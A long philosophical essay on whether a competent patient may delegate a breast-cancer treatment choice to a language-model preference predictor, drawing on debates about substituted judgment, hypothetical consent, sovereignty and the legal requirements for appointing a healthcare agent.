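For an unconscious patient this is an attractive answer. If she wanted to get well but refused treatment because she was afraid of the needle, her fear was an obstacle to her own aims. It would be strange for her doctors to keep acting on that fear when she can no longer overcome it. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* supports a similar view with the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between what a person judges worth doing and what moves her to act. She acts freely when the two agree. The patient with the phobia judges the drugs worth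 having, but her fear moves her to refuse them.

What "as I would decide" means matters more when the patient is competent. Suppose Ana is terrified of radiotherapy because she watched her father go through it, and would refuse it if anyone asked her. A model designed to follow her deeper values may discount the fear and choose the smaller operation followed by radiotherapy, which she would have refused. Ana will be aware of all this, and if she has the operation but then cannot face the radiotherapy, she will be left with a treatment that neither she nor the model would have chosen and a higher risk of the cancer returning in that breast.

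Earp and colleagues also hold that a competent patient's current choices take priority, so in their view Ana's refusal would stand. The model's answer would therefore apply only as long as nobody asked her about it.

Ana might still want a model like this. People ask a friend to make sure they keep a dental appointment because they know they will want to skip it that morning. If Ana told the company that her fear of radiotherapy should not determine the choice, the model would be following her instructions when it discounted the fear. Without such an instruction, the company has decided for her which of her motives count.

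That decision can be hard to defend. Ana's habit of getting unpleasant things over with might be a weakness she would like to lose, or part of how she thinks a sensible person lives. *A Mixed Judgment Standard* takes its test for values from the philosopher John Doris, who associates a person's values with desires that are strong and lasting, that she has for their own sake, that nothing else could replace without loss, and that guide and justify her plans. Ana's habit has lasted for decades and shapes many of her plans, but she probably doesn't want to be hasty for its own sake.

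The paper's example shows how much can depend on this. Phil, a retired philosopher, lived for rational inquiry and his family, but late in life he developed an anxiety that made even small decisions frightening. A stroke has left him permanently unconscious on a respirator. The paper doesn't count the anxiety as one of his values, so his daughter, reasoning from what he cared about, would have the respirator switched off. But it concedes that if Phil had really come to value security above everything else, she should reason from that instead. The evidence about his last years might look much the same in both cases.

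Even a settled list of values doesn't determine a decision, because values can conflict. Ana cares about her body, her sleep and her mornings in the sea, but her diaries may never show how much of one she would give up for another. *A Mixed Judgment Standard* raises this objection to Phillips and Wendler's proposal. The paper suggests instead that the surrogate ask what she would decide if she held the patient's values, and weigh them using her own judgment. It admits that the result is strictly a joint decision, not the patient's. A language model that chooses by Ana's values would be in a similar position, because the values would be hers but much of the weighing would come from text that other people wrote.

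The paper rejects any extension of its method to patients who have capacity, calling it "a step too far". It argues that knowing what matters to someone does not reveal how she would decide on that basis, and that making the decision herself is a key part of her autonomy. This argument is about clinicians who act on a patient's values without involving her. Ana has invited the model to choose, so the point about autonomy may not apply to her in the same way. The point about knowledge still applies, because a model could describe Ana's values perfectly and still fail to predict which treatment she would pick.

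### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers have long used informed choice to explain what makes something good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes a well-known version by Peter Railton. Roughly, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid information about his situation and made no errors in reasoning. Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

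The informed Lonnie is an adviser who chooses for someone less informed than he is. This matters for Ana's model because an Ana who had absorbed every fact about breast cancer might be so used to the subject that the yearly scans no longer bothered her. She might then choose to keep the breast if she were deciding for herself. But the model should forecast what the informed Ana would want for the actual Ana, who will lie awake worrying about the scans.

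Connie Rosati criticized theories of this kind in a 1995 paper. According to Norlin's (1995) review of it, the "Ideal Advisor" would have to grasp, in imagination as well as intellect, the various ways the person's life might go. Rosati argues that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. Taking in so much information might change a person's character, and the actual person could reasonably ask why she should listen to the person she would become. A nurse who has seen hundreds of mastectomies may think of the operation as routine. If Ana would come to think so too after learning everything the nurse knows, her new view might reflect insight or only the effect of long exposure.

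Rosati also objects that the theory identifies a person with her current motivations, which may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are part of what motivates a person, so her informed self can take them into account. This seems right. If Ana has written that she wants to become less hasty, a model can include that wish. But the reply doesn't help when information has changed the adviser, since Ana's present ideals may give her no way to judge whether the change was for the better.

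Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable. An adviser who ranks possible lives needs to know what each is like from the inside, but experiencing one can make it impossible to experience another properly. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish woman who doesn't know what the outside world offers. An adviser who has lived outside can't experience her life as she does, because her not knowing is part of it.

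Ana's problem is much smaller than ranking whole lives. Her surgeon could tell her most of what she needs to know in one long conversation, and women who have had each operation could tell her much of the rest. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments against an adviser who knows everything are strong, but they leave room for a modest version of the informed choice, in which a model corrects only the mistakes Ana would recognise as mistakes. For example, if she thinks that radiotherapy to the breast will make the hair on her head fall out, as chemotherapy often does, she is wrong and would be glad to be corrected.

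But if she would be glad to hear it, the surgeon can tell her. Correcting false beliefs is useful in a model of an unconscious patient because nobody can inform the patient herself. With a competent patient, a person could make most of the safe corrections by talking to her. The model would add only guesses about how some vivid experience would change her mind.

It would also be very hard to show that this guesswork was accurate. In *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, Broström (2007) argues that a surrogate should look for the choice the patient would have made if she had been well informed, had thought the matter through and had not been under undue influence. Agreement rates measure how well surrogates predict patients' actual answers, so he thinks they cannot show that surrogates are bad at finding this idealised choice. For all anyone knows, surrogates may be better at finding it than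 at predicting actual answers.

A company could defend its predictor in the same way, and customers should be wary. Whenever the model and Ana disagreed, the company could say that the model had predicted what she would choose if she were thinking clearly. Zhang and Ma found that language models were more rational than the people they stood in for. Those models forecast people's likely choices poorly, but a company could still claim that they forecast informed choices well, and nobody could tell whether that was true.

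### Being glad of it later

Later approval seems easier to check because one can wait and ask, but the choice can change the person who answers. *Uncomfortable Decisions* (Bloom and Paul, 2022) describes someone who could become either a dentist or a pianist. As a dentist, she would be wealthy and comfortable and would rate her happiness at +4. As a pianist, she would rate it at only +2 but would say that a life devoted to music was much more satisfying. Whichever she became, she would be glad not to have become the other.

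An AI that goes by happiness would recommend that she become a dentist. But becoming either a dentist or a pianist would change what she cares about. If she is content as a dentist, the choice may have satisfied the preferences she had when she made it, or it may have replaced them with others that dentistry happens to satisfy. Paul argues that someone who relies on the AI alone can't know which. The scores don't show which either, because the +4 and the +2 come from two people who have learned to want different things.

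Bloom disagrees with Paul about what people want from the process of deciding, but he accepts that choices shape how people later judge them. Both note that this also happens with trivial choices. People who must choose between two things they value about equally tend to like the chosen one more afterwards and the other less, even if they chose without knowing which was which. It remains an open question whether the effect is as strong when a model makes the choice.

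Breast surgery will probably change Ana less than a career would, but she would quite possibly be glad of either operation, the smaller or the larger, once she had it. In that case, a model that forecasts later approval gives no reason to pick one over the other.

It also needs a date. Two months after surgery, the Ana who had the larger operation may be recovering at home while the other is still travelling to radiotherapy, but in ten years the other may be better off. Luck adds a further difficulty, because if cancer returns in the breast she kept, Ana may bitterly regret the smaller operation even though it was a sound choice given what anyone knew at the time. A sensible model would have to average over the possible outcomes, and the resulting figure would not be the judgment Ana reaches in any of them.

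Some researchers hope that more detailed simulation will help. They propose a "digital life model" that would simulate how one person's life might unfold under different conditions, so that she could better understand how likely the various outcomes are and how much she can expect to value them. It is meant to help with difficult personal decisions, including those that change a person profoundly. Its proponents don't yet know whether anyone can build one, and they list changes in a person's values, which make the dentist and the pianist hard to compare, among the main technical obstacles. Even a perfect model would only show Ana what each future self would think. If she is deciding, she can look at both and ask herself which she cares about more. A binding proxy would have to answer that question for her, and more simulation would not supply the answer.

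Simulated futures can also influence the preferences they are supposed to inform. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 192 participants. The researchers aged images of the participants' faces, cloned their voices and used a language model to simulate who they might be in 30 years. According to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, some participants talked with one future self, some with two, and some with three, the third of whom had taken a path suggested by an AI. A control group only imagined their futures. Participants who talked with all three said they would choose the AI's suggestion 20% of the time.

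These were statements of intention, and the researchers had designed the avatars to prompt deeper thought, not to identify the best path. But the avatars described only positive outcomes, because imagining bad futures can cause distress. People who found the avatars more persuasive were also more likely to change their decisions. If Ana met a cheerful older self who had kept her breast, she might well want to keep hers. The avatar's cheerfulness would not be evidence that she had chosen well, because the designers had built it in.

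### Is there always an answer to predict?

Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) write in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* that most clinical ethicists have at some point asked what a patient would say if they could talk to her right now. In *What the patient would have decided* (2007), Broström, Johansson and Nielsen challenged the natural assumption that this question has an answer and that the only difficulty is finding it. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate has to imagine that the patient is competent, but the standard doesn't specify how competent she is, what mood she is in or what is going on around her. Different details can lead to different decisions, so the question may have no definite answer until somebody fills them in.

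A surrogate trying to decide as the patient would can imagine her in several different states, and each has drawbacks. The surrogate could imagine her at the last moment when she was competent, but many people lose their abilities slowly, and her judgment may already have been poor by then. Imagining her when she was most capable might mean going back decades. Imagining her in her most typical state may not help either. In one example, the patient was mildly depressed for most of his life and would probably not have made up his mind at all. The surrogate could also imagine the patient under ideal conditions, but that patient never existed, and it is hard to see how obeying an imaginary person respects the real patient's autonomy.

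Broström and his co-authors were writing about incapacitated patients, whom we have to imagine as competent. Ana is competent, so we only have to imagine her willing to choose. If someone offers her the two treatments today, she will ask for the model. Any other answer assumes that something makes her decide, and her choice may depend on what that is. If the surgeon needs an answer by five o'clock, she takes the larger operation. After a fortnight at her sister's house, she might take the smaller one. Ana would make either choice, depending on the circumstances, and "as I would decide" doesn't specify which one is meant.

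Psychologists have found a related problem in how people form preferences. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, with one bet giving a high chance of winning a small amount and the other a low chance of winning a larger amount. Many people chose the safer bet but, when asked to price each bet, put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. If they had been reporting a ranking they already had, their choices and prices should have agreed. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, and that how the question is asked affects which preference they construct.

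Medical choices can also depend on how the options are described. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. 18% chose radiotherapy when the figures were given as how many patients survived, and 44% did when the same figures were given as how many died. In cases like this, there may well be a fact about what someone would choose under each description, and a good model could predict both. But there may be no further fact about what they would choose regardless of the description.

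People don't construct every preference on the spot. The participants in Park and colleagues' study mostly repeated their survey answers two weeks later, and Ana surely doesn't construct her love of swimming again each time someone mentions it. People are most likely to construct a preference when a decision is unfamiliar and sets things they care about against each other, and Ana's decision meets both conditions.

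The philosopher Ruth Chang raises a doubt that would remain even if Ana's preferences were perfectly stable. Suppose Ana thinks hard and finds neither treatment better. If the two were exactly equal for her, any small improvement to one should make it the better choice, yet sparing her a single hospital visit might leave her just as torn. Chang concludes that two options can be comparable without either being better and without being equal, and she calls such options "on a par". Others, such as John Broome, explain cases like this by vagueness, so that it is indeterminate which option is better. On either view, a model may fail to identify the treatment that best fits Ana's values because no single treatment does.

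There could still be a fact about which one she would pick. But Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can give herself a new reason by committing to one of them. Ana could decide to be someone who keeps her breast and puts up with the scans, and she would then have more reason to favour the smaller operation. Her old diaries can't contain that reason. A model might predict which option she would commit to, but its prediction would not give her the reason that committing would.

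One reply to these doubts is that a proxy may only need to choose an answer Ana could accept as hers, rather than find a unique right one. Broström defends a similar view of human surrogates. In his view, the point of substituted judgment is to show respect for the patient by taking her perspective seriously and interpreting it charitably. That rules out imagining her on her worst day, for example, but it doesn't require one detailed specification of her. On this account, a respectful surrogate does no moral harm merely by guessing wrong.

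A model can't show respect in Broström's sense, but the idea of a range can be extended to it. Ana could name the conditions under which she would not want to be taken at her word, such as panic or a false belief about the treatment. The developer could then run the model under many other conditions, varying how much time she has, how the question is worded and whom she has talked to. If the model picks the smaller operation nearly every time, nobody needs to know which version of Ana is the right one. The developer should vary the model as well. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, points out that whoever builds a predictor must choose which information to include and how to weight it, and that there may be several reasonable ways to do both. He was discussing population data and patients with nobody to speak for them, but two companies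 could also build reasonable models of Ana that disagree.

This reply works well when there are ten options and the range excludes eight of them. Ana has only two, and if both are acceptable, the range gives no basis for choosing between them. The model can still pick one, but its pick would be as arbitrary as a coin toss. Bloom and Paul observe that people dislike deciding important matters at random even when they can't tell the options apart, so Ana may well prefer the model's pick to a coin toss. But if she prefers it because she thinks it is what she would have chosen, she is mistaken, and the company should tell her that it was a tie.

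When the model's predictions are split, the company would first have to find out why. Ana may be unsettled, or the model may have too little evidence about her. One rough test is to give the model more of her records and see whether the split narrows. Another is to ask Ana about similar imaginary decisions, worded in different ways, and see whether her answers change as often as the model's. If her answers are steady and only the model's vary, the model lacks evidence about her. More data may not help if her answers change just as often, because she may have no settled choice to predict.

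## Why a correct guess does not replace asking

Suppose none of these difficulties arises. Ana has a settled choice and the model predicts it correctly, but she has never asked the model to decide anything. Her surgeon gets hold of a copy, learns that she would choose the larger operation, and schedules it without speaking to her. Ana will receive the treatment she would have picked, but she will still have good reason to be furious.

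Her complaint is hard to explain if respecting someone's autonomy only means giving her what she would choose.

### A transfusion and a lunch order

Enoch (2017) argues in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* that people use the word "autonomy" for two separate concerns. One is non-alienation, which is that a person's life should fit her own deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, which is that she should have the last say over what is hers to decide. A person who has the last say usually also lives by her commitments, so the two are easy to confuse.

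Schwan, in *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, separates them with two pairs of cases. Pat and Chris both arrive at an emergency room unconscious, and each will die without a blood transfusion. Pat wants to live and doesn't object to transfusions. Chris is a Christian Scientist whose convictions forbid them. Neither can consent or refuse, but the doctors have a reason to treat Pat that they don't have to treat Chris, because the two patients have different commitments.

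Sally and Hugo, who both recently started a low-carb diet, are running late for a talk with a free lunch. A friend offers to save them some food and texts to ask whether they want a salad or a hoagie (a large filled roll). Sally asks for the salad and Hugo asks for the hoagie. A model that knew about Hugo's diet might well have predicted the salad, and the salad might even suit his plans better. The friend should still bring each of them what they asked for, even if their deep commitments are the same.

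Schwan accepts that some readers will disagree about what should happen to Chris in the end, or even about Hugo's lunch. His argument requires only that the doctors have more reason to give the transfusion to Pat than to Chris, and that the friend has more reason to bring a salad to Sally than to Hugo.

Enoch's own example of sovereignty is also about food. His daughter worries about his health and sometimes won't pass him the salt. He tells her that he understands the risks and wants it anyway. None of his deep commitments depends on having salt, so her refusal doesn't alienate him from anything. But it is his dinner and his body, so if she still refuses, she fails to respect his autonomy.

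The surgeon who acts on a correct guess makes the same mistake as the daughter, with far more at stake. Even if the larger operation fits Ana's life well, the surgeon has made a decision that was hers to make.

### The argument for asking

The distinction supports an argument about preference predictors:

1. Substituted judgment serves non-alienation, for patients who cannot exercise sovereignty.
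2. A competent person can exercise sovereignty over her own treatment.
3. When a person can exercise sovereignty, only a decision she actually makes can respect it.
4. A forecast of her choice, however accurate, therefore gives nobody authority to act on it unasked.

This extends what Enoch and Schwan wrote. Both discuss people who can decide for themselves as well as people who can't, but neither was writing about AI models in these papers.

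### What substituted judgment protects

The dispute over predictors for incapacitated patients is evidence about the opening premise. Critics objected that Rid and Wendler's predictor fails to respect patients' autonomy. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler replied that this depends on what autonomy means. If respecting it means letting people make their own decisions, a predictor cannot violate an unconscious patient's autonomy, because she cannot make any. If it also means helping her life go the way she wanted, a more accurate prediction is an improvement, so their defence relies on non-alienation.

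Schwan (2022), in *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor*, finds this defence convincing as a reply to people who would reject any use of the predictor, but he thinks some uses could still threaten a patient's autonomy. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, also finds the defence convincing. But he raises an objection based on higher-order preferences (roughly, preferences about one's own preferences) and considers it at least as strong as the ones the defence answers.

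One of Jardas and colleagues' examples is harder to accept. Tilquin is unconscious after a car accident, and Suarez has to decide for her. He knows that she was not proud of her birthplace and didn't want anyone to consider it when making decisions for her. The predictor has a 75% chance of matching what she would want if he enters her birthplace, and a 55% chance if he leaves it out. According to Jardas and colleagues, entering it is better for Tilquin's autonomy and goes against only her wishes about how her surrogate decides.

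This is debatable even for Tilquin. It would be very odd to say the same of a competent patient, because how she decides and whom she consults are as much her choice as the decision itself. Ana's request is entirely about how her treatment gets chosen, so a theory of autonomy that set such wishes aside would barely apply to her.

Annoni objects that predictors cannot respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost the capacity to decide, but this objection applies to substituted judgment in general. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, he explains that predictors could still be useful for honouring a patient's unique identity and making the decision less of a burden for her surrogates.

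Earp and colleagues agree that identity matters, but they hold that respect for autonomy comes in degrees. Following a patient's known values still respects the autonomy she used to have, though less fully than following her own decision would. They add that if Annoni's standard required explicit and specific consent every time, many accepted practices would fail it, including advance directives, broad consent to the use of stored tissue in research, repeat prescriptions and the emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

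In most of these examples, the patient had already made a decision when she wrote the directive, agreed to the storage of her tissue, or accepted the original prescription. The emergency patient is the only one who may not have decided anything. The examples show that a decision can keep its force in situations the person didn't foresee, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to delegate. They are weaker evidence that a prediction can respect autonomy without such a decision.

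Much of this disagreement is about which concern should be called "autonomy". *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, suggests that a similar difference may explain why their attitudes to AI prediction varied so widely. If a doctor thinks of autonomy as sovereignty, a prediction seems futile because it doesn't help the patient understand her options and choose. By the same reasoning, a relative's decision is futile too. But a doctor who thinks of autonomy as non-alienation would see a better prediction as a real gain.

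The argument for asking depends on the premise that an unconscious patient does not exercise sovereignty when somebody predicts her choice correctly. Neither Annoni nor Earp and colleagues claim that she does. If Annoni is right that substituted judgment protects the patient's identity and not her autonomy, there is even less reason to let a prediction replace a competent person's decision.

A more serious difficulty is that patients can lose capacity and still make decisions. Schwan imagines Dilara, who has moderate dementia and needs dialysis. She can't understand even the basics of the procedure, but she firmly refuses it, saying, "I'd like my blood to stay in my body." Schwan argues that this is a genuine decision about something hers to control, although he leaves open whether doctors should treat her anyway. If he is right, doctors would have to weigh a forecast based on the values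 Dilara held before her dementia against what she is saying now.

Moore and colleagues have a related worry that clinicians now use substituted judgment crudely, automatically putting authenticity first. The premise is therefore safest for patients like Pat and Chris, who currently cannot decide anything. Dilara's case does not excuse the surgeon who doesn't ask Ana, because if even Dilara's refusal carries some weight, a competent person's decision surely does.

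### Competent but out of reach

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that competent adults should make their own medical decisions. Funer and Hempeler describe this principle as part of the ethical basis of modern healthcare. Schwan argues that competence matters so much because someone who understands her options and can reason about them will probably choose in line with her deep commitments, so letting her decide tends to serve both sovereignty and non-alienation. Hugo's order shows that it doesn't always serve both.

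But there may not be time to ask a competent person. Enoch describes a man who is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unstable. A bystander knows about the danger but doesn't speak the man's language, and finding an interpreter would take too long, so the bystander holds him back by force. This may well be permissible, because the man would have changed his plans if he had known. Once the interpreter arrives, though, the bystander can no longer appeal to what the man would have said.

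Ana's surgeon has no such excuse, because Ana is in the consulting room, they share a language, and there is time to talk before deciding.

### Hypothetical contracts and hypothetical water

The claim that only an actual decision counts has a famous precedent in political philosophy. John Rawls defended his principles of justice as the ones people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, the owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would sell it for $100 if anyone offered. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have accepted that price on Monday.

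Consent seems to work the same way. Giving consent means using a power, and a power has no effect until somebody uses it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person.

He nevertheless defends hypothetical consent in some cases. He argues that whether a hypothetical substitute is good enough depends on why the real thing mattered. Water matters to a thirsty person because it quenches thirst, and imaginary water can't do that. Consent matters for more than one reason. When it serves to protect people from treatment that goes against their deep commitments, what they would have agreed to can be a reasonable guide. This is why it makes a difference that Pat would have accepted the transfusion and Chris would have refused it.

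A critic might reply that hypothetical consent adds nothing, because if Pat would have agreed out of a wish to live, that wish is already a reason to treat her. Enoch answers that she could have agreed for many reasons, such as fear of death, a sense of duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. On his view, the fact that she would have agreed may be what makes it permissible to treat her, whatever her reason.

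However, hypothetical refusals don't all have the same force. Like Earp and colleagues, Enoch thinks that an unwanted fear of needles counts for little once the patient is unconscious. A Christian Scientist's refusal still counts against treating her, because it comes from a belief at the centre of her life.

All of this concerns non-alienation. But when consent matters because of sovereignty, Enoch agrees with Dworkin that hypothetical consent is no consent. If the decision about the salt is his and he has made it, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently in other circumstances. Enoch suggests that contracts are mainly about sovereignty, and that this may be why Dworkin's remark is so persuasive.

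Sovereignty matters more in some areas than in others. Enoch thinks that if a person has said no to sex, no fact about what she would have agreed to could make it permissible. He is less sure about a conscious patient who refuses a life-saving transfusion only out of fear of needles, and allows that doctors may be permitted to give it. Even then, the patient's refusal would count against the treatment, and something important, such as saving his life, would have to outweigh it. Ana's two treatments offer similar chances of survival, so the surgeon has no comparable reason to override her right to decide.

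An accurate forecast may still make it less wrong to act without asking. Enoch points out that consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible, and that hypothetical consent might do the same. A surgeon who correctly guesses Ana's choice probably wrongs her less than one who removes a breast she would have kept.

The forecast might also give Ana a reason to choose the larger operation without giving the surgeon permission to perform it. Jardas and colleagues mention in a note that competent people could consult a predictor when they are unsure what they want, or compare its forecasts with their own preferences and record any disagreement in an advance directive. In both cases the person considers the forecast and then decides.

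### Waking a stranger and borrowing a book

Everyday life seems to be full of exceptions to the rule that only a person's actual decision is enough. When a passenger has fallen asleep on a train, a stranger might gently touch his arm at the last stop to wake him. The passenger hasn't agreed to this, but he obviously would. If Sally's phone is switched off, her friend can guess that she wants the salad and bring it to her, and nobody would think the friend had wronged her.

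Enoch suggests that in such low-stakes cases hypothetical consent may only be evidence of something else that matters. The passenger presumably wants to get home, and the stranger's confidence that he would agree to be woken is a sign of that. Asking is also impractical, because the stranger can't find out whether the passenger wants to be woken without waking him, and the friend can't reach Sally.

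Sally can still refuse the salad, because her friend is only offering it on a guess. A surgeon who operates on a guess gives the patient no chance to refuse.

A more awkward case comes from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, whom Enoch cites. A colleague is away, and you would like to borrow one of his books. He would gladly agree if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking. You correctly predict his answer, yet he still has a complaint if you act on your prediction. Little is at stake, so the complaint can't depend on the choice being important.

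One possible solution is a better predictor that also forecasts whether the colleague would mind not being asked. Enoch considers something similar when he suggests asking what the colleague's ideal adviser would want, instead of what the colleague would agree to. People who live together constantly make this kind of guess, for example about which jumpers they may borrow. But they have usually asked in the past or been told to help themselves, so the guess often rests on some actual permission.

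For Ana, the extra forecast would have to be that she doesn't mind the surgeon choosing between the two operations without consulting her. That forecast might be correct, but it would still be a guess about something that is hers to decide, and the surgeon could just ask her.

Guesses can be more helpful once a person has decided something. If a composer's score contains an obvious slip, Enoch thinks there is a case for saying that an editor who corrects it respects her sovereignty over the piece. If Ana signed a form that named the wrong breast, the surgeon would not respect her decision by following the form. An editor or surgeon who corrects such a mistake uses what they know about the person to work out what she decided. They can't do this against her protests. If the composer insists that the note is right, the editor may still have good reasons to change it, but respect for her sovereignty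 is not one of them.

### If the model knows better

Segers (2023), in *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows*, responds to a proposal that recommended AI predictors partly because surrogates have a biased view of what the patient prefers. Segers suggests that this reasoning raises a more fundamental question about whether doctors may overrule considered preferences, possibly including those of competent patients. Segers does not recommend this, and thinks it would require a much broader debate about what it means to do good in medicine.

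If the surgeon trusts the model over Ana's sister because it is more accurate about Ana, the same reasoning could lead the surgeon to trust it over Ana herself. Patients are biased about themselves too. Ana may be wrong about how much the yearly scans would trouble her, and she is choosing during one of the worst months of her life.

Ana's sister can only provide evidence about what Ana wants, so a more accurate source can reasonably replace her. Ana provides evidence about herself too, and on some questions she may be less accurate than the model. But when she tells the surgeon which operation to perform, she is also making the decision, and a model that correctly predicts her answer has not made it for her.

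This reply depends on sovereignty. Someone who cared only about non-alienation would have no principled reason to prefer Ana's answer to a better-informed forecast of what suits her. Enoch describes a committed Christian Scientist who, conscious and close to death, loses his resolve and asks for a transfusion. Doctors who followed an accurate model of his deepest commitments would withhold it. Enoch thinks the doctors should clearly give him the blood, although he admits that the value of saving a life may explain this as well as the man's right to decide. Hugo's lunch is a cleaner test because nobody's life depends on it, and his friend should still bring the hoagie.

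Enoch argues that a dictatorship whose laws matched the deep commitments of all its subjects would still be a dictatorship, because they would have no say in how it governed them. A hospital that used perfect models of competent patients to choose their treatment, without asking them, would be open to the same objection.

A surgeon is probably less likely to override a patient openly than to do so subtly. After seeing the forecast, the surgeon might describe the predicted option more warmly, or start to doubt the competence of a patient who contradicts the forecast. If the surgeon asks the patient before looking at the forecast, it can't influence how the surgeon puts the question.

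### Ana has answered

The argument so far is against acting on a forecast without asking the patient. In the original case, Ana's surgeon did ask her, and Ana said she would have whichever treatment the model picked.

Suppose Hugo had answered his friend's text with "get me whatever you think I'd have". The friend would still have to guess, and might bring the salad because of the diet. But by guessing, the friend would be doing what Hugo asked. Hugo could complain that it was a bad guess, but hardly that nobody had consulted him.

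Ana's request changes her case in the same way. While competent, she decided how her treatment should be settled. That decision now helps justify following the model, along with the fact that she would have chosen this operation. Sovereignty therefore gives the surgeon a reason to take her request seriously. A surgeon who ignored it and picked an operation for her would be overriding what she had said, much as the daughter does when she keeps the salt.

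Ana has not chosen between the two operations, though. If the model picks the larger one, its choice is a forecast of a decision she never made, and the surgeon can connect it to her only through her request. Whether that request is enough depends on what a person can authorise someone or something else to decide for them.

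## Whether appointing the predictor gives it authority

Ana could put her request in writing, naming the model, describing the two operations and telling her surgeon to perform whichever one the model picks. By signing that statement, she would be authorising the model to decide for her.

### The case for the appointment

The strongest argument in Ana's favour is that choosing who decides is itself a decision, and people make such decisions all the time. A couple tells an architect to pick the door handles. A woman signs a power of attorney letting her brother sell her flat, and must then honour the price he agrees to even if she would have held out for more. Ana may choose to have her breast removed, so it would be odd if she couldn't choose who makes that decision.

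Gerald Dworkin (2008), who is not the Dworkin who wrote about hypothetical contracts, explains in *The theory and practice of autonomy* (first published in 1988) why delegation need not make a person less autonomous. He treats autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. On this view, a monk or soldier who has thought about it and wants to live under orders is not less autonomous for that reason alone, provided nobody manipulated him into wanting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the opposite of autonomy as guidance by outside forces that a person "cannot authentically embrace". That description does not seem to fit Ana, who knows what is guiding her and has asked for it.

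Some philosophers would still object that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, as Robert Paul Wolff claims. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur 2024) sets this claim against the work of Joseph Raz, who thinks an autonomous person need not decide every issue for herself on its merits. On his view, she sometimes uses her autonomy wisely by recognising that she would do better to follow someone else. She still relies on her own judgment to decide whom to follow.

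Dworkin and Raz make a good case that Ana's request can be autonomous. But an autonomous request can still be invalid, for instance if she misunderstood what she was signing, and a valid one can still be unwise. If her request is valid, the surgeon may act on the model's choice. Ana could still reopen the question at any time, and whether she has good reason to accept the model's choice instead depends on what she gains by accepting it.

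### What a valid appointment requires

The Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 2023, a model law for US states, sets rules for appointing a human agent. Under the *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* in the Delaware Code, a person making a treatment decision must understand the decision's nature and consequences, including the main risks and benefits. To appoint an agent, she only has to recognise who the agent is and understand the general nature of her relationship with the agent. A woman with dementia might therefore be able to appoint her daughter even if she can no longer weigh the risks and benefits of dialysis.

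The lower requirement makes sense for a daughter, whom the woman has known for decades. Ana does not know the model nearly as well, so she needs to know more about it. Above all, she must know whether it models her likely choice or her values, because the two kinds of model would pick different operations. If she signs without knowing which kind she has, she has probably not authorised either.

She also needs to know how often the model is wrong, both in general and about her, so a company that quotes only its average agreement rate has not told her enough. She should see the results of a test on her own answers and know whether the model's choice between the two operations changes with the wording of the question. Someone should also tell her plainly if nobody has tested it on real surgical decisions. She doesn't need to understand fine-tuning, just as a woman who appoints her brother doesn't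 need to understand how his brain works.

The appointment must also be voluntary. Delaware requires an adult witness who reasonably believes the signer is acting in a "voluntary and knowing" way, and who is neither the agent nor the agent's spouse or partner. By the same reasoning, an employee of the company that sells the model shouldn't witness Ana's signature. A hospital might pressure her to appoint the model because it finds the model quicker than a second consultation, or an insurer might do so because it prefers the cheaper operation.

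Ana's fear is harder to assess. She wants the model to decide because deciding distresses her. But distress alone can't make a request involuntary, because then few people with cancer could consent to anything. Her request would be more troubling if she turned to the model only because the surgeon refused to give her another week.

Ana should define the scope of the appointment with similar care. Delaware's optional form has a box that lets an agent depart from the patient's written instructions when he thinks this would be in her best interest. If she leaves it blank, he must follow the instructions even when he thinks something else would be better for her. Ana's statement needs an equivalent box to settle whether the model may correct for her haste. Her statement covers the two operations the surgeon described. If a new scan finds a second tumour and changes what each operation would involve,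 the model has no authority over the new decision unless she extends it. She should also say what happens if the model can't predict which operation she would prefer.

Finally, Ana must be able to revoke the appointment. In Delaware, a patient can generally revoke an agent's appointment by any act that clearly shows she means to, including telling a health professional. Ana should be able to dismiss the model just as easily until the anaesthetic takes effect. An appointment may also need renewing as a person's values change, but this is a larger problem for proxies that serve for years than for one that makes a single choice this month.

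### What Ana gains by following it

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer is called the service conception, because it holds that an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- **Normal justification:** the person would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority than by not following it.
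- **Independence:** on this matter, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for herself.
- **Dependence:** the authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to her.

A walker who follows a mountain guide in fog is a simple example. She has reasons to avoid the cliff whether or not the guide is there, the guide is better at avoiding it, and she loses little of value by letting the guide pick the path.

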